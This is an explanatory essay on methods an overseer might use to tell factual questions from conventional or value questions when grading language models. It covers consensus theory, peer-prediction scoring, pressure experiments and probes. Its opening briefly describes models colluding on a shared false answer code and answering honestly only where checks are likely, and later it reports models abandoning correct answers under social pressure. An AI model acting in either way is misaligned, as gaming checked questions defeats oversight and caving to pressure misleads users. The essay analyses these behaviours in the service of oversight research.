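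A participant in an online forum discussion about training truthful models has proposed a way to rule out the bad equilibria. The participant hypothesized that if the developer can check even a small fraction of the answers by experiment, and lets the results affect the rewards, models that have settled on a false code would lose out on reward. The participant had not yet tested this, even on artificial data.

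On factual questions, models that all reverse their answers score the same as models that all answer honestly, so even a small penalty for reversed answers on checked questions makes honesty the better outcome for the group. Getting one model to answer honestly while the others keep reversing takes a larger incentive. Its score on each unchecked question would fall from 0.28 bits to −0.92, a loss of 1.2 bits. If the developer checks one question in a hundred, an honest answer on a checked question must score about 119 bits more than a reversed one to make up for the losses on the other 99. The developer can set the reward that high, provided the models can't tell in advance which questions will be checked.

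No experiment will check whether the road charge is fair. A model that can identify questions of value could therefore answer honestly about traffic and air quality, where its answers might be checked, and use the shared code on fairness. Honest habits learned on the checked questions might carry over to the others, but the reward itself would not encourage this.

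## Can the answers alone show that a question has no right answer?

An overseer who wants to give agreement about fairness less weight than agreement about air quality has to sort the questions first. Reading every question takes time and judgement, so a program that could sort them using only the models' answers would be convenient.

Agreement between models can be weak evidence of whether a question has a right answer. Suppose models agree on 80% of factual questions and 90% of conventional ones, and the overseer initially considers a question equally likely to be either. If the models agree on it, the probability that it is factual is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%, only three percentage points below the initial 50%. If they disagree, the probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, but they disagree on only 15% of the questions.

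Agreement rates vary a lot among open questions and among factual ones, which makes agreement less useful for telling the two kinds apart. In Parikh's census, the most common answer made up 99% of the answers for deserts and 23% for virtues, although both were open choices. Liu's panel was unanimous on 85% of one set of factual problems and 13% of another. An overseer could raise or lower the agreement rate for either kind of question by choosing different examples.

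### Two worlds with the same answers

No statistic computed from the answers alone can show that a question has no right answer, because models can give exactly the same answers whether or not one exists.

Imagine two worlds where people in a certain region call every medicinal plant either "warm" or "cool". In one world, the warm plants contain a substance that slightly raises body temperature. People noticed this centuries ago and recorded it with some mistakes. In the other world, none of the plants affects body temperature. Somebody once drew up a list, and later generations kept to it because a shared list made it easier to talk about remedies. The books happen to be word for word the same in both worlds. Three models learn from those books and then classify fifty plants, so their answers are also the same in both worlds.

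Bayes' rule describes what the overseer can learn from them:

Odds of a truth after seeing the answers = odds before × (probability of these answers if there is a truth / probability of these answers if there is only a convention)

The two probabilities in brackets are equal, so the odds don't change. If the probabilities stay equal, neither collecting more answers nor doing any calculation on them can tell the two worlds apart. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Temperature readings could tell the worlds apart, but the table of answers doesn't include them.

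Facts and conventions probably leave different patterns in what people write. For example, people who can check a fact may correct their mistakes over time, while nothing forces them to correct an arbitrary list. But an overseer who relies on such a difference is adding an assumption about how truth affects what people write. Street and the realists disagree about that assumption on moral questions.

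### Inferring an answer key from agreement

Anthropologists were working on a similar problem long before language models existed. A researcher arriving in an unfamiliar community knows neither the answers to questions about local customs nor which people know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among people's answers, an approach called cultural consensus theory.

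It assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person has a fixed competence, D, across questions of similar difficulty. Competence is the probability that the person knows the key's answer. Someone who doesn't know it guesses evenly among the L options. Two people match if both know the answer, or by luck if at least one is guessing, which gives:

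Match rate = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

Rearranging this gives the product of their competences:

D₁D₂ = (L × match rate − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose the three models, A, B and C, classify the fifty plants. With two options, the corrected figure is twice the match rate minus 1.

| Pair | Matching answers | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A and C | 33 of 50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
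| B and C | 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the two products that include A and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared: 0.40 × 0.32/0.20 = 0.64. So A's competence is 0.8, which makes B's 0.5 and C's 0.4. With more respondents, there are more pairs than unknown competences, and no set of scores will fit every pair perfectly. The researcher then uses factor analysis to find the set of scores, called the first factor, whose products come closest to the whole table.

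The last step is to infer the key by giving more weight to competent respondents. A respondent with competence D gives the key's answer to a two-option question with probability (1 + D)/2, so the odds in favour of that respondent's answer are (1 + D)/(1 − D). These are 9 to 1 for A, 3 to 1 for B and about 2.3 to 1 for C. If A calls a plant warm and the other two call it cool, B's and C's odds multiply to about 7 (3 × 2.3), so the odds are 9 to 7 in favour of warm. The inferred answer is therefore "warm", with a probability of 56%, even though the majority said "cool". When all three agree, their answer has a 98% probability of matching the key.

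These steps don't depend on whether the plants affect body temperature, so the overseer gets the same competences and the same answer key either way. If the plants do affect it, competence might be knowledge of plants, and if they don't, it is knowledge of the list.

Even if the overseer knows that the questions have right answers, they can't tell from the arithmetic whether the inferred key is the right way round or exactly reversed. Competences of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.4 have the same three pairwise products as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Negative values would mean that the models do worse than guessing and that the inferred key is reversed. Romney and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that nobody has negative competence.

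That assumption worked well when they tested the theory on facts. Forty-one students answered 40 true-or-false trivia questions, and the competences inferred from their agreement correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from the correct answers. The inferred answer key was wrong on one question, because most students thought that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus.

The researchers also used answers from a town in Guatemala, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%, a clear sign of a single answer key. Average competence was 0.82, and confidence in every answer in the inferred key was above 99.99%. But polio is contagious, and 17 of the 24 people had said it was not. If all of them had average competence, that majority of ten would make the odds about ten billion to one that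 the key's answer is "not contagious".

For an anthropologist, this is not an error, because the aim was to describe what people in the town believed. Romney and colleagues call the assumption of a single answer key "common truth", but they explain that this means the respondents share a culture. An overseer who read 99.99% as the probability that polio isn't contagious would be misusing the method.

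### One key, several keys or none

The same townspeople agreed much less about which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, a traditional distinction in Latin American medicine. The average correlation between two people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.69 for contagion. The first two factors were almost the same size, and 11 of the 23 people who did this task had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that people did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

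The analysis did not show which question was factual and which had no right answer. In a different town, every child might have learned the hot and cold categories, and the answers would then have produced one strong key. People might also have disagreed just as much about a fact that none of them could have known.

Later versions of the theory can find several answer keys at once. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) distinguishes objective truths, such as the weight of an ox, from intersubjective ones, such as who leads a group, which depend on what the members think. If parts of a population hold incompatible views, an intersubjective question can have more than one "ground truth" (the paper's term for an answer key).

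Gürkan and Suchow also applied this idea to a survey of 2,105 American adults about responsible uses of AI in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024). They found four answer keys, each shared by one group, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people in the groups. One group was consistently more positive than the rest and another consistently more negative, differences that a plain average would have hidden.

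Finding four keys doesn't mean that the questions have four right answers, or none. Some items in the survey were about values, such as whether it is responsible to use AI in military conflict. Others were at least partly factual, such as how large a role AI had played in spreading misinformation. People can form opposing camps on both. Every pattern that the analysis can detect has examples with and without a right answer:

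| Pattern in the answers | Example with a right answer | Example without a single right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Which cities are national capitals | Which side of the road people should drive on, asked in one country |
| Several keys | Whether a disputed vaccine is safe | How many continents there are, asked in several countries |
| No key | Whether each of fifty trees has an even number of leaves | Which of two similar colours is nicer |

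The number of keys is still useful to know. An overseer who finds several should ask whether the groups interpreted the question differently, learned different conventions or hold different values. Finding only one key is less helpful when the respondents are language models, because their answers are not independent. If all the models learned the same mistake, it will become part of the key, and the models that repeat it will get higher competence scores.

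### Ten models and the World Values Survey

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used cultural consensus theory to compare models with people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and values. They covered 10 countries and 12 subject areas. Ten models answered each question under six prompts, most of which told them to answer as someone from a particular country would. This gave 60 sets of answers per country.

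They then inferred one answer key from the people's answers and another from the models', and calculated how often the two matched. They also compared how strong each consensus was, measured as the share of variation that the first factor explains. A positive difference means the models' consensus was stronger. The table gives averages for five countries with low ethnic diversity, such as Japan, and five with high diversity, such as Peru.

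| Subject | Matching keys: low diversity | Matching keys: high diversity | Difference in strength: low diversity | Difference in strength: high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

On religious values, the models' answer key matched people's on most or all questions, but the models agreed with their key more strongly than people agreed with theirs. On science and technology, the models also agreed more strongly than people did, but their key was mostly different from people's. The difference in strength was similar for both subjects, so Pothugunta and Lalor could tell which of the models' keys matched people's only because they had the survey.

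The scale may explain part of the mismatch on science. People rated statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith" from 1 to 10, and two keys count as matching only if they round to the same number. The questions about corruption had four options, which makes an exact match easier. But the questions about well-being also had four options, and the models did badly on those.

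The measures have other limits. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that they averaged and rounded the answers instead of using a formal model for ranked responses. The 60 sets of answers came from only ten models, each tested with six prompts, and five of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model that gives the same answer under all six prompts raises the measured consensus without adding an independent opinion. When the researchers analysed each prompt separately, the prompt's wording changed the results less than the subject and the type of country did.

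They also point out that if everyone gives the same answers, the method can't estimate differences in competence. An overseer would therefore learn least from it when models agree most.

Asking how someone from Peru would answer also turns the question into one about what Peruvians believe, so even a perfect prediction of their religious views would not be evidence that those views are true. Pothugunta and Lalor make a similar point about competence scores, which they say measure closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge.

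### Asking what other people will say

An overseer can collect more information by asking respondents to predict each other's answers. In 2004 the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that uses such predictions. It is designed for questions of opinion where nobody can check whether a respondent is being honest.

Each person answers a question and estimates what share of the group will give each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate estimates. The other rewards giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

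Score for an answer = log₂(actual share / typical predicted share)

Suppose 30% of people answer "yes" when asked whether eating meat is wrong, while the typical prediction was 20%. "Yes" scores log₂(0.3/0.2), or 0.58, and "no" scores log₂(0.7/0.8), or −0.19.

People don't know these shares when they answer, but their own opinion gives them a clue. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong knows of at least one person who thinks so, and tends to expect more objectors than other people do. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Someone who approves of eating meat has the same reason to say "no". Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium in a large group whose members start with the same expectations and learn from their own opinions in this way. As with peer prediction, the result is about whether people report what they think. A person can honestly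 report a false belief, or a preference that is neither true nor false.

The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, uses the same comparison to look for the right answer. It selects whichever answer is more common than people predicted. For example, suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 20% correctly say "no", but only 5% would say "no" if it were the capital. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict that between 5% and 20% say "no", so the average prediction must be below 20%. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, and the rule selects it although 80% of people said "yes".

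Suppose we apply the rule to eating meat, and people are unsure whether objectors make up 10% or 30% of the population. If the real figure is 30%, the average prediction will be lower, and the rule will give "yes". If it is 10%, the average prediction will be higher, and the rule will give "no". In both cases the result shows whether people underestimated or overestimated the number of objectors.

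For Philadelphia, that is evidence about the capital because the number of people who say "no" depends on where the capital is. A moral realist could argue that the number of people who object to eating meat also depends on whether eating meat is wrong. An anti-realist could reply that other people underestimate the number of objectors because objectors tend to keep quiet. The answers and predictions would be the same whichever of them is right.

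### When a model disagrees with its own prediction

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used an existing set of 4,407 statements, from plain facts to proverbs. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each statement and whether most other people would. A group of 2,046 people answered the same two questions about 50 statements each. The researchers used people's answers to score the models, without assuming that any statement had a correct label.

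The models' answers to the two questions differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree. Of the 21 people who rated the aphorism, 12 agreed with it.

A gap like this is evidence that the model is not just repeating what it expects most people to say. The model may think that people share a factual misconception, it may hold a minority view on a question of value, or it may interpret the statement differently from the people whose answers it is predicting. For example, nobody has measured what share of success comes from showing up, so a model that takes the aphorism literally has good reason to reject it, while expecting most people to accept it as advice.

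The prediction can also be wrong. When the researchers used GPT-3.5's probabilities to simulate a population, 95% of it agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", but only 40% expected most others to agree. Among real people, 86% agreed and 95% expected others to. Small gaps may be even less informative, because the researchers counted only whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher probability. A model that gave "yes" 51% on one question and 49% on the other would be recorded as answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

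On a purely conventional question, a competent respondent's own answer should rarely differ from their prediction about others, because under Lewis's definition people follow a convention and expect others to follow it. Someone who says that everyone in France drives on the right, but that the correct side there is the left, has probably misunderstood the question.

If gaps appear on 15% of factual questions and 2% of conventional ones, finding a gap raises an overseer's probability that a question is factual from 50% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.02), or 88%. Finding no gap lowers it only to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.98), or 46%, which is about as uninformative as agreement was. The 88% figure also depends on the question being either factual or conventional. If gaps are as common on questions of value as on factual ones, finding a gap doesn't help the overseer tell those two apart.

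To use the test, an overseer would have to replace these invented rates with real ones. Some patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found might help. They gave each statement a score combining how strongly people agreed about it and how well they predicted the majority. Statements that raters had labelled as facts scored 9.4 points higher, out of 100, than those labelled as opinions. But patterns found in people don't always hold for models. People scored higher on literal statements than on figures of speech, while a population simulated with Gemini Pro 1.0 scored higher on figures of speech. An overseer would therefore need to measure the rates separately for each model, using questions that someone had already read and sorted.

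## Which experiments could separate fact from convention?

Models could give the same answers whether they had learned a fact or a convention, so an overseer needs more than the answers already collected to tell the two apart. The overseer could change something that should make no difference to a fact, such as the language of the question, and ask again. They could also look for a different kind of evidence, such as the mistake that caused a disagreement or a measurement in the world.

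Any such test can mark a question as having no single right answer when it has one (a false positive), or fail to mark a question that has no single right answer (a false negative).

### Changing the question

It makes sense to clarify a question before running the other tests, because they give confusing results when the question is ambiguous. The overseer lists the possible readings and asks about each separately. "Who won the championship?" becomes several questions with one right answer each. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" might become one question about factory-farmed hens and another about a deer shot by a hunter, and people will still disagree about both. Clarifying can also mislead. If the overseer replaces "wrong" with "harmful to animals", the models may agree on the new question for good reasons while the original remains open.

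The next test is to change the language or the country. Schools teach different things about continents in different places, but polio is contagious everywhere. Translators can spoil this test by using words that point to a particular country. *Location Not Found* (2026) warns translators against using "Knesset" where the question is meant to be general, because the word ties the answer to Israel.

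Experiments should also vary language and country separately. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) argues that models shouldn't treat a user's language as a direct sign of which country's rules apply. An overseer could ask how many continents there are, in both Portuguese and English, for a pupil in Brazil and for one in Australia. If the answer changes with the pupil's country, it is probably a convention. The overseer should change who is asking but not what the question is about, because "How hot is it in July?" has different factual answers in Brazil and Australia.

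Censorship can make a fact look like a convention. If a government banned all mention of a famine, so that nearly everything written in the national language denied it, models might deny the famine in that language and describe it in every other. The answers would vary by language, as they do for continents, even though whether people starved is a matter of fact. Models' moral verdicts also change with language without reliably moving closer to local opinion, so some variation may just reflect poor training in a language.

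Comparing a model's answers across languages detects conventions that differ between communities, but it misses those that the whole world shares. For example, a model will say in any major language that a week has seven days, yet people could have chosen another number, and revolutionary France tried a ten-day week in the 1790s.

Rewording the question is an easier test to run. Someone who knows a fact can usually give it however the question is worded, so an answer that changes with the wording may not rest on knowledge. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that the values models express are inconsistent across responses of different lengths. But models' factual answers can also change with wording, and models will answer "seven" to almost any paraphrase of the question about the week. Rewording therefore measures how firmly a model holds to an answer, and the overseer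 needs factual questions of similar difficulty for comparison.

### Asking for a different answer

In one experiment, two models named the same city more often when the prompt offered a reward for matching, so something other than the facts can change their answers. The experiment used only questions with no single right answer, so it can't show how the same instructions would affect answers to factual questions.

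An experiment could ask a model for an answer that differs from the usual one but is still correct. If the model's first answer was "oak", it can give "elm". If its first answer was "seven continents", it can give "six, as some countries teach". If its first answer was that polio is contagious, it should reply that there is no other correct answer. Only telling the model to differ from a partner would be a poor test for facts, because it might comply by giving a false answer.

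A model might invent an alternative just to comply with a request for one. On a hard factual question, it might also present a rival theory as equally correct because it can't determine which theory is true. The overseer could measure both problems by including questions with known answers.

### Pushing models towards and away from an answer

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to good and bad pressure. Nine models answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options and an answer key. The moral questions came from the ETHICS collection, which Machidon and colleagues also used. The models then answered the questions again with a note added, which claimed without giving reasons that experts, or most respondents, favoured one of the options.

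Notes came in three strengths and pointed towards or away from the key's answer. Each note appeared in three separate prompts: one with a basic instruction, one with a request to reason briefly first, and one with an instruction not to conform to outside opinion without evidence. In all, there were 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses.

A change is harmful when a model abandons the key's answer under pressure, and helpful when it moves from the other answer to the key's. With the strongest notes and the basic instruction, models made harmful changes to 31.8% of the factual answers they had got right and helpful changes to 40.2% of those they had got wrong. On moral questions, the harmful rate was 37.1% and the helpful rate was 36.8%. Kim and Flanigan divided each model's helpful rate by its harmful rate, and the ratios averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones.

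| Model | Accuracy before pressure: factual | Accuracy before pressure: moral | Helpful/harmful ratio: factual | Helpful/harmful ratio: moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 48.6% | 3.26 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 47.9% | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6% | 49.4% | 2.43 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 50.3% | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0% | 53.4% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8% | 52.1% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
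| Mistral-24B | 74.3% | 49.8% | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2% | 50.1% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 49.7% | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Average | 69.1% | 50.3% | 1.58 | 1.04 |

The factual ratio tended to be higher for models with better factual accuracy, but the moral ratio showed no such trend. Brief reasoning raised both moral rates to about 51%, and the instruction not to conform lowered them to 16% and 17%, so neither made the models much more selective. Kim and Flanigan suggest that models can compare pressure with a stable reference on factual questions but have no similar reference on moral ones.

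If they are right, a ratio near 1 could be a sign that a group of questions has no right answers. But the models' accuracy on the moral questions was at chance before anyone applied pressure, and this alone could produce a ratio near 1. In both kinds of change, a model abandons its first answer because a note opposes it, and the kinds differ only in whether the answer key marks that first answer as right. If the key is unrelated to the models' answers, it divides them into two groups at random, so both groups should change equally often.

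Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It has learned the answers to 600 and abandons those 10% of the time under pressure. It guesses the other 400, gets half of them right, and abandons its guesses 50% of the time. The harmful rate is (60 + 100)/800, or 20%, and the helpful rate is 100/200, or 50%, so the ratio of helpful to harmful is 2.5. If we shuffle the answer key so that half of the learned answers and half of the guesses count as right, both rates become (30 + 100)/500, or 26%, and the ratio falls to 1, although the model behaves exactly as before.

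The example also casts doubt on the usual interpretation of a high ratio. This model scores 2.5 without ever evaluating whether the note is right, because it changes guesses more readily than known answers.

Several findings suggest that the labels or the format are at fault in the real experiment. GPT-4o did much better than the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B on the factual questions but worse on the moral ones. Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models matched the majority view of the study's annotators on 88% to 89% of cases from the same collection. Those models were newer and were compared with annotators instead of the collection's own labels, but the gap is very large.

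The models weren't answering the moral questions at random, either. Kim and Flanigan repeated their analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. Their counts imply that this was true of 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, or 67%, whereas nine coin tosses would agree that well only 18% of the time. Yet the models' answers to those questions matched the key just 51% of the time. The models may share moral views that the key contradicts half the time, or they may all default to the same letter when a question confuses them. Kim and Flanigan used these questions to rule out ambiguity as the cause of the low ratio, but their check doesn't address the problem with the key.

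Even the factual ratio is unreliable for individual models, since three of the nine scored below 1. GPT-4o's 3.26 also raises the average ratio, and dividing the two average factual rates gives only 1.26.

The rate at which models abandon their moral answers doesn't depend on the key in the same way. Models gave up more than a third of their moral answers because of an unsupported claim about experts or a majority. They abandoned 41.2% of the moral answers to which they had given a probability above 90%, compared with 19.3% of such factual answers. This comparison covers only seven models, and Kim and Flanigan call it exploratory. It suggests that models keep their confident factual answers more often than their confident moral ones. But abandoning an answer easily doesn't always mean that the question has no right answer. Llama-3.2-1B abandoned 67.9% of its correct factual answers and only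 11.5% of its moral ones.

A better experiment would compare moral questions on which models clearly beat chance with factual questions on which the same models are equally accurate. It should also include questions about conventions, because the ratio might be as high for them as for facts. For example, a model that has learned that the week has seven days will probably resist pressure to say eight and accept a correction to seven. An overseer would also need an answer key to tell which pressure was helpful, and the questions that most need sorting into fact and convention don't have one.

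### Models that learned from different texts

Agreement among today's models might reflect the web text they share. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) raise this possibility in *Introducing talkie*, which presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

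A model trained only on historical text has an advantage over a current model told to answer like someone from 1900, because it "has no posterior knowledge to suppress", as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) says in presenting models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also seems better at period style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of that period much better than a current model did.

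For the question about continents, an overseer could compare the probabilities that talkie and its twin assign to "five", "six" and "seven" after the same opening words. Using the base models avoids most of the influence of post-training, so if the models disagree, the difference must come largely from the texts they were trained on. The overseer would then need to find out whether people had learned something new or just changed their practice. For example, researchers discovered in the 1980s that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. A model trained only on texts up to 1930 wouldn't know this, so its answer would be out of date rather than based on a different convention.

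Ignorance is a serious problem for this test, because a historical model that gives an unusual answer about ethics or physics may simply be weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They asked several historical models about events from before each model's cutoff, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some correct detail. The better of TypewriterLM's two assistant versions answered correctly for 6.2% of events, and talkie's assistant did so for 34.5%. Levine and colleagues found that talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, though removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

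Modern text can also leak into the training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, and Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 US Civil Rights Act to a volume that the library catalogue had dated by the year its series began. They point out that leaked values would be harder to notice than leaked events. The assistant version of talkie was also exposed to modern influence because its developers used current Claude models to rate its replies and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid such influence by limiting TypewriterLM's training replies to words from the historical source, plus a few function words.

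The people who wrote old texts weren't a cross-section of society. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes the characters talkie produces as mostly well-off, literate people, such as physicians and journalists, with a surprising number in London. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. If a model trained on such texts accepts eating meat, that is better evidence of the views of writers whose books libraries kept than of the views of everyone who lived at the time.

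Shared sources can explain agreement between models from different periods, because modern training text includes old books and many later works that draw on them. Comparing models trained on separate traditions would be more useful. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, whose training texts owe much less to English writing than a modern model's do. If its output and TypewriterLM's both condemned the same action, shared sources would be a less likely explanation, though a shared convention or an evolved attitude would remain possible.

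### Making models find the mistake

When changing the language or the model produces disagreement, the overseer can ask what caused it. The philosopher Crispin Wright gave a criterion for this in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). An area of thought has what he calls cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it will involve somebody's cognitive shortcoming, such as missing evidence or faulty reasoning. He makes exceptions for disagreements that come from vague claims, vague standards, or different ideas of how much evidence is enough.

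In *On Being in a Quandary*, Wright (2001) lists some factual claims that people might dispute, such as the claim that infant mortality was significantly higher in Victorian times than in Roman times. Good data may be hard to find, "significantly" is vague, and the people arguing may be prejudiced or ignorant.

An overseer could turn the criterion into a procedure. If two models disagree about infant mortality, each first states exactly what it is comparing, for example deaths before the first birthday in England around 1870 and in Italy around the year 100, which removes much of the vagueness. Each model then sets out its evidence and reasoning, and points to a specific mistake in the other's case. It could say "you counted graves, and infants are often missing from cemeteries", but not "you underestimated Roman infant mortality", which assumes its own conclusion. Someone checks the alleged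 mistake against the sources. New copies of both models then receive the corrected evidence and answer again, without being told which side found the mistake. If they now agree, the mistake probably explains the original disagreement.

On continents, one model might cite American textbooks and the other Brazilian ones. Both could describe their textbooks correctly, so the procedure would find no mistake. On eating meat, it might find that one model had underestimated how much hens suffer. If the models still gave that suffering different weights after the correction, calling either weight wrong would require assuming that the other was right.

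The procedure needs a disagreement, which is a problem when all the models agree. An overseer can look for a dissenter in another language or period, or tell a model to argue as one. That model's arguments may be worth reading, but its mistakes don't show why anyone would really disagree.

Models may also admit to mistakes they didn't make. Kim and Flanigan examined 250 cases in which a model reasoned briefly and then gave in to misleading pressure on a moral question. In 82% of them, the model had worked the note into its reasoning. The classification depends partly on the doubtful answer key, but the result is a good reason to have someone check an alleged mistake instead of accepting the model's admission.

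Philosophers have worried that the criterion is too easy to meet. Kölbel discusses a short proof that seems to show that in any disagreement, even one about Matisse, somebody believes something untrue. If that counts as a shortcoming, disputes about taste have cognitive command too, which is why the procedure requires models to describe a mistake without relying on the disputed answer. In *Warrant and Objectivity*, Barton explains that Wright addressed the problem of blameless disagreement by appealing to a special kind of ignorance, which Wright calls quandary. Roughly, when nobody knows the answer or any way of finding it, nobody is entitled to insist that one side must be wrong. Barton criticises this answer and proposes another.

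The procedure can also produce a false positive. In the 3:16 interview *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, Wright calls an area objective if the best methods of assessing its claims "constrain a unique answer" to each question. He adds that people can describe an independent reality even when their best methods are inadequate. Two models might interpret the surviving Roman graves with equal care and still disagree about infant mortality, although a definite number of infants died. Finding a mistake also provides limited evidence, because cognitive command is a claim about every possible disagreement in an area, and an overseer can examine only a few.

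### Asking the model what kind of question it is

The quickest test is to ask models whether a question is factual, conventional or a matter of value. This may work for familiar examples, since many people have written that the number of continents is a convention. But when people dispute the classification, the models' agreement about it raises the same doubts as their agreement about the answer. If ten models all classify morality as a matter of opinion, they may have learned this from the same essays.

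Whether a model calls a moral claim "true" also matters little. As Barton explains, Wright holds that sentences can be true in a minimal sense if they have the right grammar and people follow accepted standards in using them. Talk about art could meet those conditions.

Researchers can try to read a classification from a model's activations instead. Most probes sort every claim into true or false, even claims that fit neither category. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added "neither", for claims that a model has too little information to accept or reject. They wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and used invented names for the third category, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

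The method trains one probe to recognise true statements, another to recognise false ones and a third to recognise the rest. It looks for a signal at every word, whereas many other probes use only the last, and then turns the three scores into probabilities. Across 16 open models, it did better than probes designed for two categories, which often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. It also generalised best to subjects it hadn't been trained on. Asking the models directly was unreliable because they tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

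"Neither" here means that the model lacks knowledge, so we shouldn't expect the probe to pick out conventions. If a model's training data repeats "there are seven continents" thousands of times, the probe would probably label the sentence true. The probe may also react partly to unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements may not capture how models represent ambiguous facts or facts that depend on context.

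Researchers could train a probe with conventions and value claims as additional categories. Canavan and colleagues showed that a probe can separate political claims from mathematics when its training labels separate them. But the people choosing the labels would have to decide where moral claims belong, and the probe would reproduce their decision.

### Checking the world

A factual answer usually implies something people could observe. For example, people can test the claim that a road charge will reduce traffic by a fifth by counting cars. The overseer can ask models to write down in advance what each rival answer predicts, then compare those predictions with what happens. Of these tests, only this one can show that a unanimous panel is wrong about the world.

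Conventions have consequences too. Someone who drives on the left in France will soon crash, but only because everyone else drives on the right. The overseer therefore has to ask what would happen if everyone changed together. A week would have ten days if everybody agreed that it did, but children would still catch polio from each other even if everybody agreed that it isn't contagious. The overseer can identify even a worldwide convention this way, though someone has to judge what would happen after a change that nobody is going to try.

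Some factual questions can't be settled by any available check. Rome left no records comparable to Victorian England's registers of births and deaths, and no new measurement can count the infants who died there. Archaeologists may find more graves, but some facts about the past are probably lost. Physicists face a different problem with the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, several of which predict the same results in any experiment they can now perform.

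Researchers can check some of the facts that bear on a question of value. They can measure stress in hens or ask former vegetarians about their health, but the results won't determine how much a hen's stress should count.

### Eight questions and seven tests

In the table below, a question passes a test if the result would suggest that the question has a single right answer, and fails if the result would suggest that it doesn't. All the results are predictions except the one for rewording "Name a tree", which Parikh measured.

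| Question | Clarify | Change language, culture or period | Reword | Ask for another correct answer | Find the mistake | Check the world | Ask the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a tree. | Any tree will do | Fails | Passes wrongly (measured) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Who won the championship? | Several questions; each passes the other tests | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
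| How many continents are there? | Depends who is asking | Fails | Passes wrongly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct? | Little change | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Fails for now | Unclear |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Narrower cases, same dispute | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Was infant mortality higher in Victorian England than in Roman Italy? | Fixes dates and ages | Passes | Passes | Passes | May fail wrongly | Unclear | Passes |
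| Did the famine happen? (censored in one language) | No change | Fails wrongly | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on the language |
| How many days are there in a week? | No change | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly | No dissenter | Fails | Passes wrongly |

The seven-day week passes four tests and fails one, so counting passes and failures would give the wrong result. It passes all four because nearly everyone uses it, and counting those passes separately would repeat the mistake of treating four similar models' answers as independent evidence. The failure matters more because that test concerns what would happen if people changed the practice.

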